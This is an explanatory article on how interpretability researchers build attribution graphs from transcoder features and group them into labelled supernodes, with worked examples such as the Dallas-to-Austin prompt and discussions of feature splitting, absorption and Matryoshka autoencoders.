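# Supernodes: how interpretability researchers group and label the learned features of language models, and what manual reading costs

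## Features, attribution graphs and supernodes

A supernode is a group of learned features that a researcher treats as one unit when reading a graph of how a language model arrived at a particular output. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to describe the internal computations of neural networks in words people can understand. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, brought it into use in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model released in October 2024.

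A language model takes in text as tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The models discussed here are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer adds something to this vector. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position separately, using many neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function to produce a number called its activation.

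### From neurons to features

Researchers have found interpretable circuits of neurons in vision models, but this approach works poorly in language models because their neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron serves several unrelated functions. A neuron in one small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers learn very little about what the model was computing from knowing that this neuron was active on a prompt. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also note in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for this kind of analysis, that neurons often have non-zero activations, which makes it hard to decide when a neuron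 is "on".

Sparse dictionary learning replaces the neurons with a larger number of units that are mostly silent. A sparse dictionary reads a vector h at one place in the model and tries to predict a vector h′ at the same or another place:

z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

predicted h′ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a feature. The encoder weights W_enc determine what a feature responds to, the decoder weights W_dec determine what it adds to the prediction, and the function f prevents negative activations. Training reduces the prediction error while limiting how many features are active at once. Hanna and colleagues note that z often has at least 32 times as many entries as h. Having many features but few active at once somewhat encourages each feature to represent one thing. Many features correspond to a concept people can name, though Ameisen and colleagues call the current methods imperfect,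 and some features remain polysemantic.

A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary that reconstructs its own input. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so its features stand in for the computation the layer performs. This difference matters for tracing circuits because an autoencoder describes what the model represents before and after an MLP layer, but not the nonlinear step between them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that sits before an MLP layer. An experiment on one input can show that this feature matters for some feature after the layer, but not whether the link holds on other inputs or whether a feature for English surnames would have the same effect. With a transcoder, the connection between two features factors into a part that is the same for every input and a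 part that depends on the input.

Anthropic's papers use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and has separate decoder weights for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all features at or before it:

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = Σ (over layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ) W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′)

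where a(ℓ′) is the vector of feature activations at layer ℓ′. The main benefit is shorter chains. On an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs of the same prompt and found an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps with a CLT, against 3.7 with an ordinary transcoder at each layer. Per-layer transcoders are easier to train and remain in wide use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, relies on them, with 163,840 features in each.

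### The replacement model

After training the transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP neurons in the original transformer with the transcoder's features, and call the result the replacement model. At each layer, the features receive the MLP's input, and the sum of their outputs replaces the MLP's output. The attention layers stay the same.

The substitution is far from exact. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model (10 million features), the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because the researchers kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained a CLT with 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was still about 22%. Small errors at one layer also feed into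 the next.

To study a single prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which adds two corrections. It takes the attention patterns and the normalisation factors (numbers by which the model rescales its vectors) from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and token position, it also adds an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's actual output and the output the features predicted. These corrections guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. However, it could still reach that output by different means, and it could respond differently from the original to small changes. Researchers have to check this separately by intervening in the original model.

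### Attribution graphs and their edges

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model's computation for one prompt and the output it leads to. It has four types of node:

- Output nodes, or output logits (a logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities), stand for candidate next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues include enough of them to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.
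- Feature nodes stand for the features active on the prompt. Each one is a feature at a particular token position, so a feature active on three tokens gives three nodes.
- Token embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents each token of the prompt, are the main inputs.
- Error nodes carry the error terms. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

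An edge is the direct effect of one node on another. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is a linear weight. To obtain the weight, one follows every direct route from what the source writes to what the target reads, through the residual stream and through attention, and adds the routes up. Routes that pass through another feature do not count, since that feature has edges of its own. The incoming edges of a feature sum to its pre-activation, the number that decides whether the feature switches on.

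Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the token "Austin" has four incoming edges. A feature for Texas has activation 4 and linear weight 0.5, so its edge is 2.0. A feature that promotes capital cities has activation 3 and weight 0.4, which gives 1.2. A feature for another state has activation 2 and weight −0.25, which gives −0.5, and an error node contributes 0.3. The net total is 3.0. If the "Austin" feature's threshold is 1, it is active with a value of 3.0, and the Texas edge equals two thirds of that value. Halving the Texas feature's activation would halve its edge and reduce the total to 2.0. Removing both the Texas and capital-city features would reduce the total to −0.2, and the "Austin" feature would be inactive.

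This method works only if everything between two features is linear, so it holds the attention patterns fixed. An attention layer computes a pattern, which sets how much each position draws on each earlier one, and then moves information in those proportions. Computing the pattern is nonlinear, but moving information according to a fixed pattern is linear, as is rescaling by a fixed normalisation factor. The transcoder handles the remaining nonlinearity, which comes from the MLP neurons.

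As a result, an attribution graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made the graph "essentially useless". One was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" led back to a feature active on the tokens after "(b)" but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Error nodes can also make a graph uninformative. When the researchers gave the model a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, so they could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

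Even where the method works, the raw graph is far too large to read, so researchers prune it: they discard the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. A node can matter a great deal through intermediaries while having almost no direct edge to the output, so the pruning algorithm counts indirect paths as well. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

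B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

with I the identity matrix. M covers paths of one step, M² paths of two steps, and so on. A node that supplies half the input of a second node, which in turn supplies a tenth of the input of the output node, gets an influence of one twentieth by that route. The algorithm ranks nodes by their total influence on the output tokens, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the whole, and then treats the edges in a similar way. A pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes.

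### Supernodes and the Dallas prompt

Ameisen and colleagues observed that attribution graphs often contain features that share some facet relevant to their role on the prompt, and that it makes sense to merge them when analysing that prompt. The merged set is a supernode. Its members are nodes, each one a feature at a token position, and the researcher gives the set a short label. The grouping depends on the prompt, since two features may belong together on one prompt, where only what they have in common matters, but need separating on another. Grouping also requires judgement, and Ameisen and colleagues call it "inherently somewhat subjective".

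The researchers also calculate edges between supernodes. They sum the rescaled edges from the source group into each member of the target group, then take a weighted average over those members. A member gets more weight if a larger fraction of its input comes from outside its own group, which keeps features that get most of their input from within the group from dominating the result.

The term "supernode" in this sense comes from the two papers of March 2025, but earlier work also treated many units as one under other names. Some circuit studies use whole attention heads or MLP blocks as components, and other researchers have proposed "meta-SAEs" to unify related features after training. Those units stay the same across prompts, whereas a person draws supernodes separately for each prompt's graph.

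The standard example is a prompt in the form of an unfinished sentence: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Austin". A person would answer in two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training data. The answer alone cannot settle which. Lindsey and colleagues computed the attribution graph, examined the features and grouped them into supernodes, among them "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The word "say" marks output features, whose main effect is to make the model more likely to produce a certain token or kind of token. "Capital" and "say a capital" are thus different groups: the former has to do with the word in the question, the latter pushes towards the name of some capital city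 as the next token. Simplified, the main paths are

Dallas → Texas → say Austin → "Austin"

capital → say a capital → say Austin → "Austin"

The two paths meet at "say Austin", which depends on both the state and the question asking for a capital. This is the two-step reading, in which Texas is a real intermediate step, and interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself support it. Lindsey and colleagues also found "shortcut" reasoning alongside the two steps, and they stress that the diagram simplifies the mechanism considerably. The supernode diagram for the same question about Oakland had the same form, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin".

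Other groups have since used the same example. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report a graph of a reworded Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker open model from Google. This graph also contains Texas features that lead to "say Austin" features, along with paths that run directly from Dallas to Austin. Two later papers on automatic grouping, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) and *ADAG* (2026), also use questions about capitals as test cases. *ADAG* tests the Dallas question on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The prompt is convenient because most readers know what a sensible intermediate step would be. That also makes it an easy case, and a method that groups its features well may do worse where nobody knows in advance what to look for.

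### Neurons as nodes

Ameisen and colleagues point out that an attribution graph can use the model's own MLP neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features, with the rest of the procedure unchanged, and some later grouping methods start from neurons. Neurons require no training, whereas they estimate that training a CLT for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take roughly 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. Neurons are also parts of the original model, so a graph that includes all of them has no reconstruction error.

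The drawback of using neurons is that polysemanticity returns. Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons as a baseline, setting every activation below a threshold to zero because strong activations are easier to interpret than weak ones. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on their measures of reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. A label for a neuron may also have to cover several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) addresses this by using language-model agents to separate the patterns a neuron responds to and revise the explanation of each against the neuron's measured activations. Polysemanticity also complicates grouping, because a neuron may belong in a supernode for only one of its functions.

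## Why one concept is spread over many features

Even a simple prompt can produce a supernode with several features. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group" followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, the supernode that promotes a D as the next letter contains six features. They conclude that a single feature is often best understood as a partial contributor to some component of the mechanism. Some of this duplication arises within a layer, where training produces several narrow features for what a reader would regard as one concept. The rest arises between layers, when later layers compute nearly the same thing again.

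### Feature splitting

Training a sparse dictionary limits how many features are active at once. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses punctuation to show how this can affect features. A small dictionary may have one feature for punctuation marks in general. A larger one has room for separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. If it also kept the general feature, every comma would activate two features where one would do. Dropping the general feature reduces the number of active features. The comma feature's decoder vector then includes both the direction for punctuation in general and what is specific to commas.

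In feature splitting, a broad concept is divided among several narrower features. Each narrow feature may be interpretable, but if the language model uses the category "punctuation mark", the dictionary no longer has a feature for it. Larger dictionaries make the problem worse. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding from Leask (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, that when a dictionary was doubled in size, only about a third of the features in the larger dictionary represented new concepts. The rest represented mostly the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, with fewer features active at a time.

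Ameisen and colleagues tested for splitting in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and looked for features active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but found none. They tested CLTs of five sizes, from 300,000 to 30 million features, and the features became less general as the CLT grew. One feature in the smallest CLT was active on six of the twelve prompts. In the largest, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt.

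The test covers one word and a dozen prompts, so it illustrates the problem without measuring how common it is. It also doesn't isolate the effect of size. Ameisen and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty as they trained larger CLTs for this model, to keep the number of active features from growing, and a higher penalty could itself encourage splitting. A smaller CLT might reduce the problem, but it captures less of the model's computation.

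Splitting also makes graphs hard to compare. If two prompts end in "during" but activate different "during" features, their graphs may have no output feature in common even where the model uses the same mechanism. A researcher who merges each prompt's features into a "say 'during'" supernode can at least see that the graphs have the same form.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, the general feature remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover, because narrower features respond to them instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

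Bussmann and colleagues observed this when they trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on a small four-layer model, which had been trained on simple children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 features, a single feature responded to words associated with girls and women, including "she", "her", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In one with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not respond to "Lily" or "Sue", each of which had its own feature.

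The sparsity penalty is enough to produce this. Suppose that a model represents "female name" by a direction p and the specific name "Lily" by a direction q, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The token "Lily" then gives the vector p + q. Let δ be the share of p that the "Lily" feature has taken over from the general one. On this token, the general feature contributes (1 − δ)p and the "Lily" feature contributes q + δp. These add up to p + q whatever the value of δ, so the reconstruction is always perfect. If the penalty is the sum of each feature's activation times the length of its decoder vector, its value on this token is

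(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The sparsity loss is 2 with no absorption, about 1.62 when δ is one half, and about 1.41 when δ is 1 and the general feature is inactive. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves the general result for a family of encoder and decoder weights indexed by δ. If one feature occurs only when another does, more absorption lowers the sparsity loss without worsening reconstruction, as long as the narrower feature sometimes occurs.

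The same incentive applies to the CLTs behind Anthropic's graphs. Their sparsity penalty levels off as a feature's activation rises, so it is nearly a fixed amount per active feature. Using one strongly active feature for "Lily" instead of two would roughly halve the penalty for representing it.

Absorption can mislead someone reading a graph more than splitting can. Bussmann and colleagues point out that it hides that the model treats "Lily" as a female name. A graph for a sentence about Jane might show a "female name" feature that promotes the pronoun "she". The graph for the same sentence about Lily would show only a "Lily" feature promoting "she", which a reader could easily mistake for a memorised association. To group the features correctly, the reader would have to know that the "Lily" feature also carries the meaning "female name", and a list of the tokens it responds to would not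 show this.

Sparsity can also cause a related distortion called feature composition, in which the dictionary merges independent concepts that often occur together. Even if a model represents colours and shapes separately, a dictionary can learn a single "red triangle" feature, so that one feature is active instead of two. Researchers could reasonably group this feature with red things or with triangles, depending on which property matters on the prompt.

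### Repetition across layers

Even a dictionary with no splitting or absorption could yield several nodes for one concept, because different layers may compute the same thing. In one form of this, which Ameisen and colleagues call "amplification", many similar features activate one another in sequence. In their example, the model should complete the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". When they used a separate transcoder at each layer, the graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed all of these into features at layer 1.

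The researchers had expected something like this. Under their hypothesis of cross-layer superposition, several MLP layers may work together on a single computational step. In the extreme case, many layers amplify the same early feature so that it is still large enough to influence late layers. In many models, the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially from layer to layer, so a signal written only once would shrink relative to the rest of the stream. This may be why later layers repeat it. A per-layer transcoder has to learn a new Copenhagen feature at each layer that repeats the signal, whereas a single cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature can represent the whole sequence because it writes to every later layer.

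This difference helps explain why the CLT graph had shorter paths on average than the per-layer graph, though that comparison used a single prompt, an analogy about capitals. Ameisen and colleagues also compared path lengths over a set of ordinary text prompts. They calculated how much of the input tokens' influence reaches the output within a given number of steps by stopping the series used in pruning at a chosen power. More of the influence travelled along short paths with a CLT on these prompts as well.

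Merging a chain during training saves the reader having to find and group its members. It also reduces what Ameisen and colleagues call "chain-breaking". If a per-layer transcoder at some layer fails to learn its Copenhagen feature, the chain stops at an error node and the reader can't trace it back to the input.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merges a concept's features from different layers during training, so its graph may no longer follow the model's own causal structure. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, followed by a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model works this way, the CLT reaches the same output through different steps. Someone who grouped the per-layer nodes by hand into a "Copenhagen" and a "Denmark" supernode would see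 influence running in both directions between them, and could still inspect the individual nodes to check the order of events. The CLT graph doesn't allow this check because it has no separate per-layer nodes.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Ameisen and colleagues made small changes to the activations of both kinds of replacement model and of the original, and compared the effects in later layers. Both kinds matched the direction of the original's effects about equally well. The per-layer version had a smaller error one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries its errors built up slightly faster over several layers. Neither is clearly more faithful to the original model on these averages, and the averages don't establish whether the loop between Copenhagen and Denmark exists in the original.

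An earlier paper, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), describes "pass-through" features, which correlate strongly with a feature of similar meaning in the next layer, as well as features that appear for the first time or disappear. It also reports clusters of related features, which an algorithm found by looking for tightly connected parts of the correlation graph. Pass-through features are weaker evidence of amplification than the Copenhagen chain, because the residual stream carries its contents forward. An autoencoder trained on it would find the same feature at successive layers even if no later layer acted on that feature. A repeated transcoder feature, by contrast, suggests that the MLP layer has written the information again.

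### Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

If a dictionary had features at several levels of generality, readers would have less to group afterwards. Ameisen and colleagues call current dictionaries "flat" and think a hierarchical version is probably necessary. They mention Matryoshka sparse autoencoders as one possible approach.

A Matryoshka autoencoder puts its features in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the input several times, using a larger initial portion of the list each time. Apart from an auxiliary term, its loss is

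loss = Σ (over sizes m) ‖h − reconstruction of h from the first m features‖²

In their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the input as well as possible on their own, which favours broad concepts that apply to many inputs. Later features contribute only to the larger dictionaries' reconstructions and can specialise.

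The "Lily" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "female name" feature but not the "Lily" feature. If the "female name" feature is active on "Lily", the smallest dictionary reconstructs p and misses q, for a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the dictionary misses both and the error is 2. An ordinary autoencoder would not have this extra error, because the "Lily" feature would always be available to supply p.

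Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka autoencoder on artificial data for which they knew the correct features. They arranged the features in a tree, so that a narrow feature could occur only if the broader one above it did. An ordinary autoencoder learned broad features that switched off when a narrower one was active. The Matryoshka version recovered the original features with little overlap.

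Their main test used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared the Matryoshka autoencoder with six other designs, including BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch of text and so fixes the average number of active features per token. BatchTopK is the most informative comparison because the Matryoshka autoencoder used the same rule and the same training data in the same order.

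Researchers measured absorption by first training simple classifiers to detect a token's first letter from the model's activations. They then identified the features that represented each first letter and checked how often these failed to activate on a token starting with that letter while a feature specific to the token activated instead. With an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka autoencoder and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka autoencoder also showed less splitting, with an average of one feature per first letter compared with three for BatchTopK.

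The Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructed the model's activations slightly less accurately than BatchTopK, explaining 70% of the variance compared with 72%. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the language model, its predictions worsened by about the same amount with either design, at least when more features were active per token. Training took about 50% longer with five nested sizes. As the number of features increased from 4,000 to 65,000, the Matryoshka autoencoder's results stayed the same or improved on almost every measure, while those of the other designs often got worse.

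Variations on the design suggest a trade-off between reducing absorption and preserving the language model's predictions. When Bussmann and colleagues gave more weight to the larger reconstructions, the predictions recovered to about the level of BatchTopK, but absorption increased. Using three nested sizes instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly further, but made the predictions considerably worse and the features considerably harder for a language model to explain.

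Other researchers have reached broadly similar conclusions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2025) cites results from the benchmark SAEBench on Gemma-2-2B, where Matryoshka autoencoders had much less splitting, absorption and composition than other designs, along with competitive reconstruction. The paper adds that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features will appear in different training runs or at different levels of sparsity. A label or group worked out for one dictionary might therefore not carry over to another.

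The results were less favourable when Bussmann and colleagues tested autoencoders on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where the board state supplies a set of known correct features. The Matryoshka version did about as well as the others when few features were active and somewhat worse when many were. The researchers suggest that the chess model's small size may be part of the reason, and they give more weight to their results on Gemma. But this is one of the few tests on a trained model in which researchers know what the features should be.

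It is also unclear how well the results would carry over to attribution graphs. First letters are an unusually tidy category, and Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people find the features more useful in manual analysis. Their autoencoder on Gemma describes the model's state at one layer, whereas attribution graphs need transcoders at every layer. A nested transcoder might supply the missing "say 'during'" feature, but nested transcoders trained separately at each layer would presumably still learn a new Copenhagen feature at each layer where the model repeated the concept.

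### Meta-SAEs

A meta-SAE is a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder vectors of another sparse autoencoder that has already been trained. It leaves the original dictionary unchanged and approximates each decoder vector as a combination of a few "meta-features". If the decoder vectors for "comma" and "question mark" both contain a direction for punctuation, a meta-SAE could recover that direction as a meta-feature, and the features that share it would be candidates for a group.

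Bussmann and colleagues used meta-SAEs to measure how much information features share. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many entries as the dictionary it analysed and used four of them on average to describe a feature. For their largest dictionaries, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK decoder vectors and 42% in the Matryoshka ones. A lower figure is better because it means the features have less in common. The gap supports the claim that Matryoshka nesting reduces overlap, though the Matryoshka features still share a good deal of structure.

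Meta-SAEs are limited as a way of forming supernodes because they use only the decoder vectors, which are the same on every prompt. Two features that write similar information will share meta-features even if they play different roles in a particular graph.

### Whether there is a right level

Researchers disagree about why features split. Some see splitting as a defect of the training method. Bussmann and colleagues argue that the problems of large dictionaries come from short-sighted training objectives, and that simple changes can overcome them. Others think there may be no single correct set of features for a dictionary to find, in which case splitting is partly a result of asking for more detail.

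Leask makes the main empirical case for the latter view, with two experiments on whether autoencoders find a unique and complete list of indivisible features. The first, called stitching, inserts features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of them improve its performance, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others can only replace existing features that behave similarly. The second experiment uses meta-SAEs, which often break down the larger autoencoder's features into combinations of features from a smaller one, so the larger dictionary's features are not indivisible. Leask recommends either looking for such a list by other methods or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

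These experiments show that current autoencoders do not find a canonical list of features, though one could still exist. The essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* discusses whether one does. It says there is good evidence that models represent many features as directions in their activations, but that the claim that they represent all or nearly all features this way, as basic units, is much more speculative. It adds that finding many examples does little to establish the general claim.

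The two sides disagree less than they may appear to. Bussmann and Neel Nanda co-wrote both Leask's paper and the Matryoshka paper, and a nested dictionary keeps several levels, so the reader can choose among them without assuming that any one level is correct. Ameisen and colleagues similarly say that interpretable concepts exist at different levels of abstraction and that researchers will want different levels at different times.

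The case for calling absorption a defect seems strong. Absorption occurred in the artificial data, whose correct features were known, and the sparsity penalty explains it without reference to anything in the language model. The model is also unlikely to use a concept like "female names other than Lily and Sue". Splitting is harder to judge. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the narrow "during" features may correspond to different contexts that lead the model to use the word, and someone studying one of those contexts might prefer to keep the features separate.

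A better dictionary would probably reduce the need for grouping but not eliminate it. When Bussmann and colleagues traced how features in small dictionaries relate to those in larger ones, they often found narrow features with more than one broader parent. To draw the result as a tree, they had to assign each of these features to the parent it resembled most. Building a supernode requires a similar choice, but it depends on the feature's role on the prompt. A feature for Dallas could belong under "Texas" or "large cities", and its similarity to other features does not determine which is relevant to a question about state capitals.

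## How researchers label features and group them by hand

A pruned attribution graph identifies each feature by a layer, a token position and an index number, so a researcher has to work out what the feature means. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes the usual procedure. The researcher starts from the output token, finds the nodes with the most influence on it, and looks at the texts on which each of those features is most active. The researcher then groups features that appear to play similar roles into supernodes, largely by intuition, and revises the groups by trial and error. Labelling and grouping overlap, since a feature is often easier to understand once the features around it have labels.

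### The evidence for a label

Ameisen and colleagues label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and the features it connects to in the graph.

To find example texts for each feature, researchers run the language model and its transcoder over a large dataset and record where the feature is active. Hanna and colleagues describe a common way to choose which texts to display. Researchers sort a feature's activations into quantiles and show a random selection of texts from each. The top quantile is usually the most informative. Ameisen and colleagues likewise show weaker examples alongside the strongest ones, and highlight each token according to how active the feature was on it. The weaker examples help show how far a label applies. If a feature's strongest examples all concern basketball but its middling ones concern other team sports, "basketball"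 is too narrow a label. The weakest examples need more caution because small activations are often polysemantic.

The promoted and suppressed tokens come from a direct calculation. Let d be the vector that a feature adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, and let u(v) be the vector with which the model scores token v. Then, leaving aside the final rescaling,

direct effect on the logit of v = u(v) · d

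The interface lists the tokens with the highest and lowest values. The calculation leaves out what later layers do with d, so the list is generally more meaningful for features in late layers than in early ones.

The texts and the token list are the same for every prompt, but the connections depend on the prompt. In the graph for the acronym prompt ("The National Digital Analytics Group", completed with "DAG"), one group of features receives input that originates from both "Digital" and "Analytics" and feeds into features that promote "DAG". These connections support the label "say DA_", where the underscore stands for a missing letter.

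The texts that activate a feature sometimes suggest a different label than its effect on the model's output. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that is usually active right before the word "Austin". Someone reading only the texts would probably label it "say Austin". However, its direct effect on "Austin" is strongly negative, which makes the model less likely to produce the word. The researchers found a similar feature for "rabbit" in a graph of the model writing a poem. They suspect that these features regulate how confident the model is in its output, but they are unsure of the exact role and do not know why such features are so common.

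Token lists can mislead as well. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives two examples from transcoders for Gemma-2-2B. An automatic labeller used the texts for one feature and described it as a mixture of locations, political words and code, but the tokens the feature promotes most are all cities. For the other feature, the most promoted tokens were no help, but the token right after its strongest activation was always the number 8, so Lin's method labelled it "say 8". An earlier method, which concentrated on the tokens where the feature was active, had labelled it "citation numbers".

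Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels that a language model had written, but generally found human labels more reliable. They mention this in passing, from their experience with one labelling system in early 2025, and give no error rates for either kind of label.

### Why middle-layer features are harder

The easiest features to label are close to the model's input or output. Input features, common in early layers, are active on a particular token or a few closely related ones. If every highlighted token in the examples is a form of the word "digital", the label is fairly obvious. Output features are common in late layers, and researchers can often label them using only the list of tokens they promote.

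Features in the middle layers tend to represent something more abstract, and all three kinds of evidence become harder to use. The highlighted tokens may have no word in common. While studying how Gemma-2-2B continues "The keys on the cabinet", Hanna and colleagues found a feature that appears to be active at the end of plural subjects. To label it, a reader has to notice a grammatical pattern across sentences on unrelated topics. The list of promoted tokens is less useful this far from the output. Connections to neighbouring features can help, but those features may have only provisional labels, so an error in one label can lead to errors in others.

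Researchers can also check an abstract label on new prompts chosen for the purpose. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found groups of features that they labelled as multilingual. They chose this label because the features were active in example texts in many languages, and because 20 of the 27 features were active on all three prompts. The prompt results are stronger evidence than the example texts alone, since the three prompts differ in language but have the same meaning. They also show that the label fits some features better than others, as the other seven were not active on all three prompts.

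Even a correct label for a middle-layer feature usually leaves a lot out. Lindsey and colleagues call the labels in their published graphs "very rough interpretations". According to Ameisen and colleagues, human interpretations are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. A reader can't tell from a label such as "Texas" which sentences about Texas activate the feature or how strongly.

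Ameisen and colleagues found significant structure even with imperfect labels for abstract features. This seems plausible for the Dallas graph, where it is enough to know that a feature has something to do with Texas. The finding is less reassuring when two features have similar labels and the explanation depends on the difference between them.

### Which features belong together

Ameisen and colleagues give several criteria for grouping nodes into a supernode. The features may be active in similar contexts, have similar relationships to the input or output tokens (which the researchers call embedding and logit effects), or have similar incoming and outgoing edges in the graph. The researchers choose criteria based on which property of the features matters for their claim about the mechanism. They do not rank the criteria or require a group to meet all of them.

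In the acronym graph, for example, Ameisen and colleagues group three features that are active on the word "Digital". They do so because only the word's first letter matters when the model is choosing the letters of an acronym, and because all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Someone describing the features in general would want to keep them apart, since each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. If the model's answer had depended on whether the word was capitalised, the same three features might have belonged in different groups.

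Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar case in the Dallas graph. One of their Texas features is active on text about the state's law and government. The legal meaning has little to do with finding the state capital, so the feature can be grouped with the other Texas features. On a question about Texas courts, it might fit better in a group about law. The feature would mean the same thing on both prompts, but the model would use a different part of that meaning.

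The group for Michael Jordan is more permissive. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completed with "basketball" with 65% confidence. The graph had two main paths. One ran from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other started from a group the researchers labelled "Michael Jordan and other celebrities" and led to features related to basketball. The celebrity group contained:

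- features that respond to the name "Michael";
- a feature in the first layer that already recognises the two tokens "Michael Jordan" together;
- features for other celebrities;
- polysemantic features that are active on "Michael Jordan" and on unrelated concepts.

One of the polysemantic features is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". A researcher labelling it from the examples that activate it most strongly would not connect it with sport. Ameisen and colleagues include it because they accept polysemantic features as long as they share a facet relevant to the prompt.

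This policy is reasonable, since the word "synergy" does not occur in the prompt and the feature must therefore be active because of Michael Jordan. If researchers left out every feature with an unrelated second meaning, they would omit part of how the model represents him. The argument against the policy is that a feature adds the same vector to the residual stream whatever activated it, scaled only by its activation. If that vector includes something specific to "synergy", the feature adds it here too, and the group's label doesn't show it. This probably doesn't matter much for the question of which sport Jordan plays, but it would matter more if someone reused the group on another prompt as a general representation of him.

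Researchers must also decide which features to leave out. For the experiment with opposites, Lindsey and colleagues wanted features that represent the meaning of "small" and of "hot". Many features seemed to be active just on those words, so they chose the ones with the most influence on the output in the graph. They also omit features that are necessary but obvious. In a graph for an addition problem, many features represent only that the prompt is about mathematics, or make the model more likely to produce some number. The answer depends on these features, but they do not explain how the model chooses the right number. A diagram of supernodes therefore shows only part of the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the model's behaviour that part accounts for.

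The nodes in a group can come from different token positions. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on several nearby tokens, with similar incoming and outgoing edges at each one. Merging these repeated nodes loses little information. But each node could in principle play a different role in the graph, so their edges are worth comparing first.

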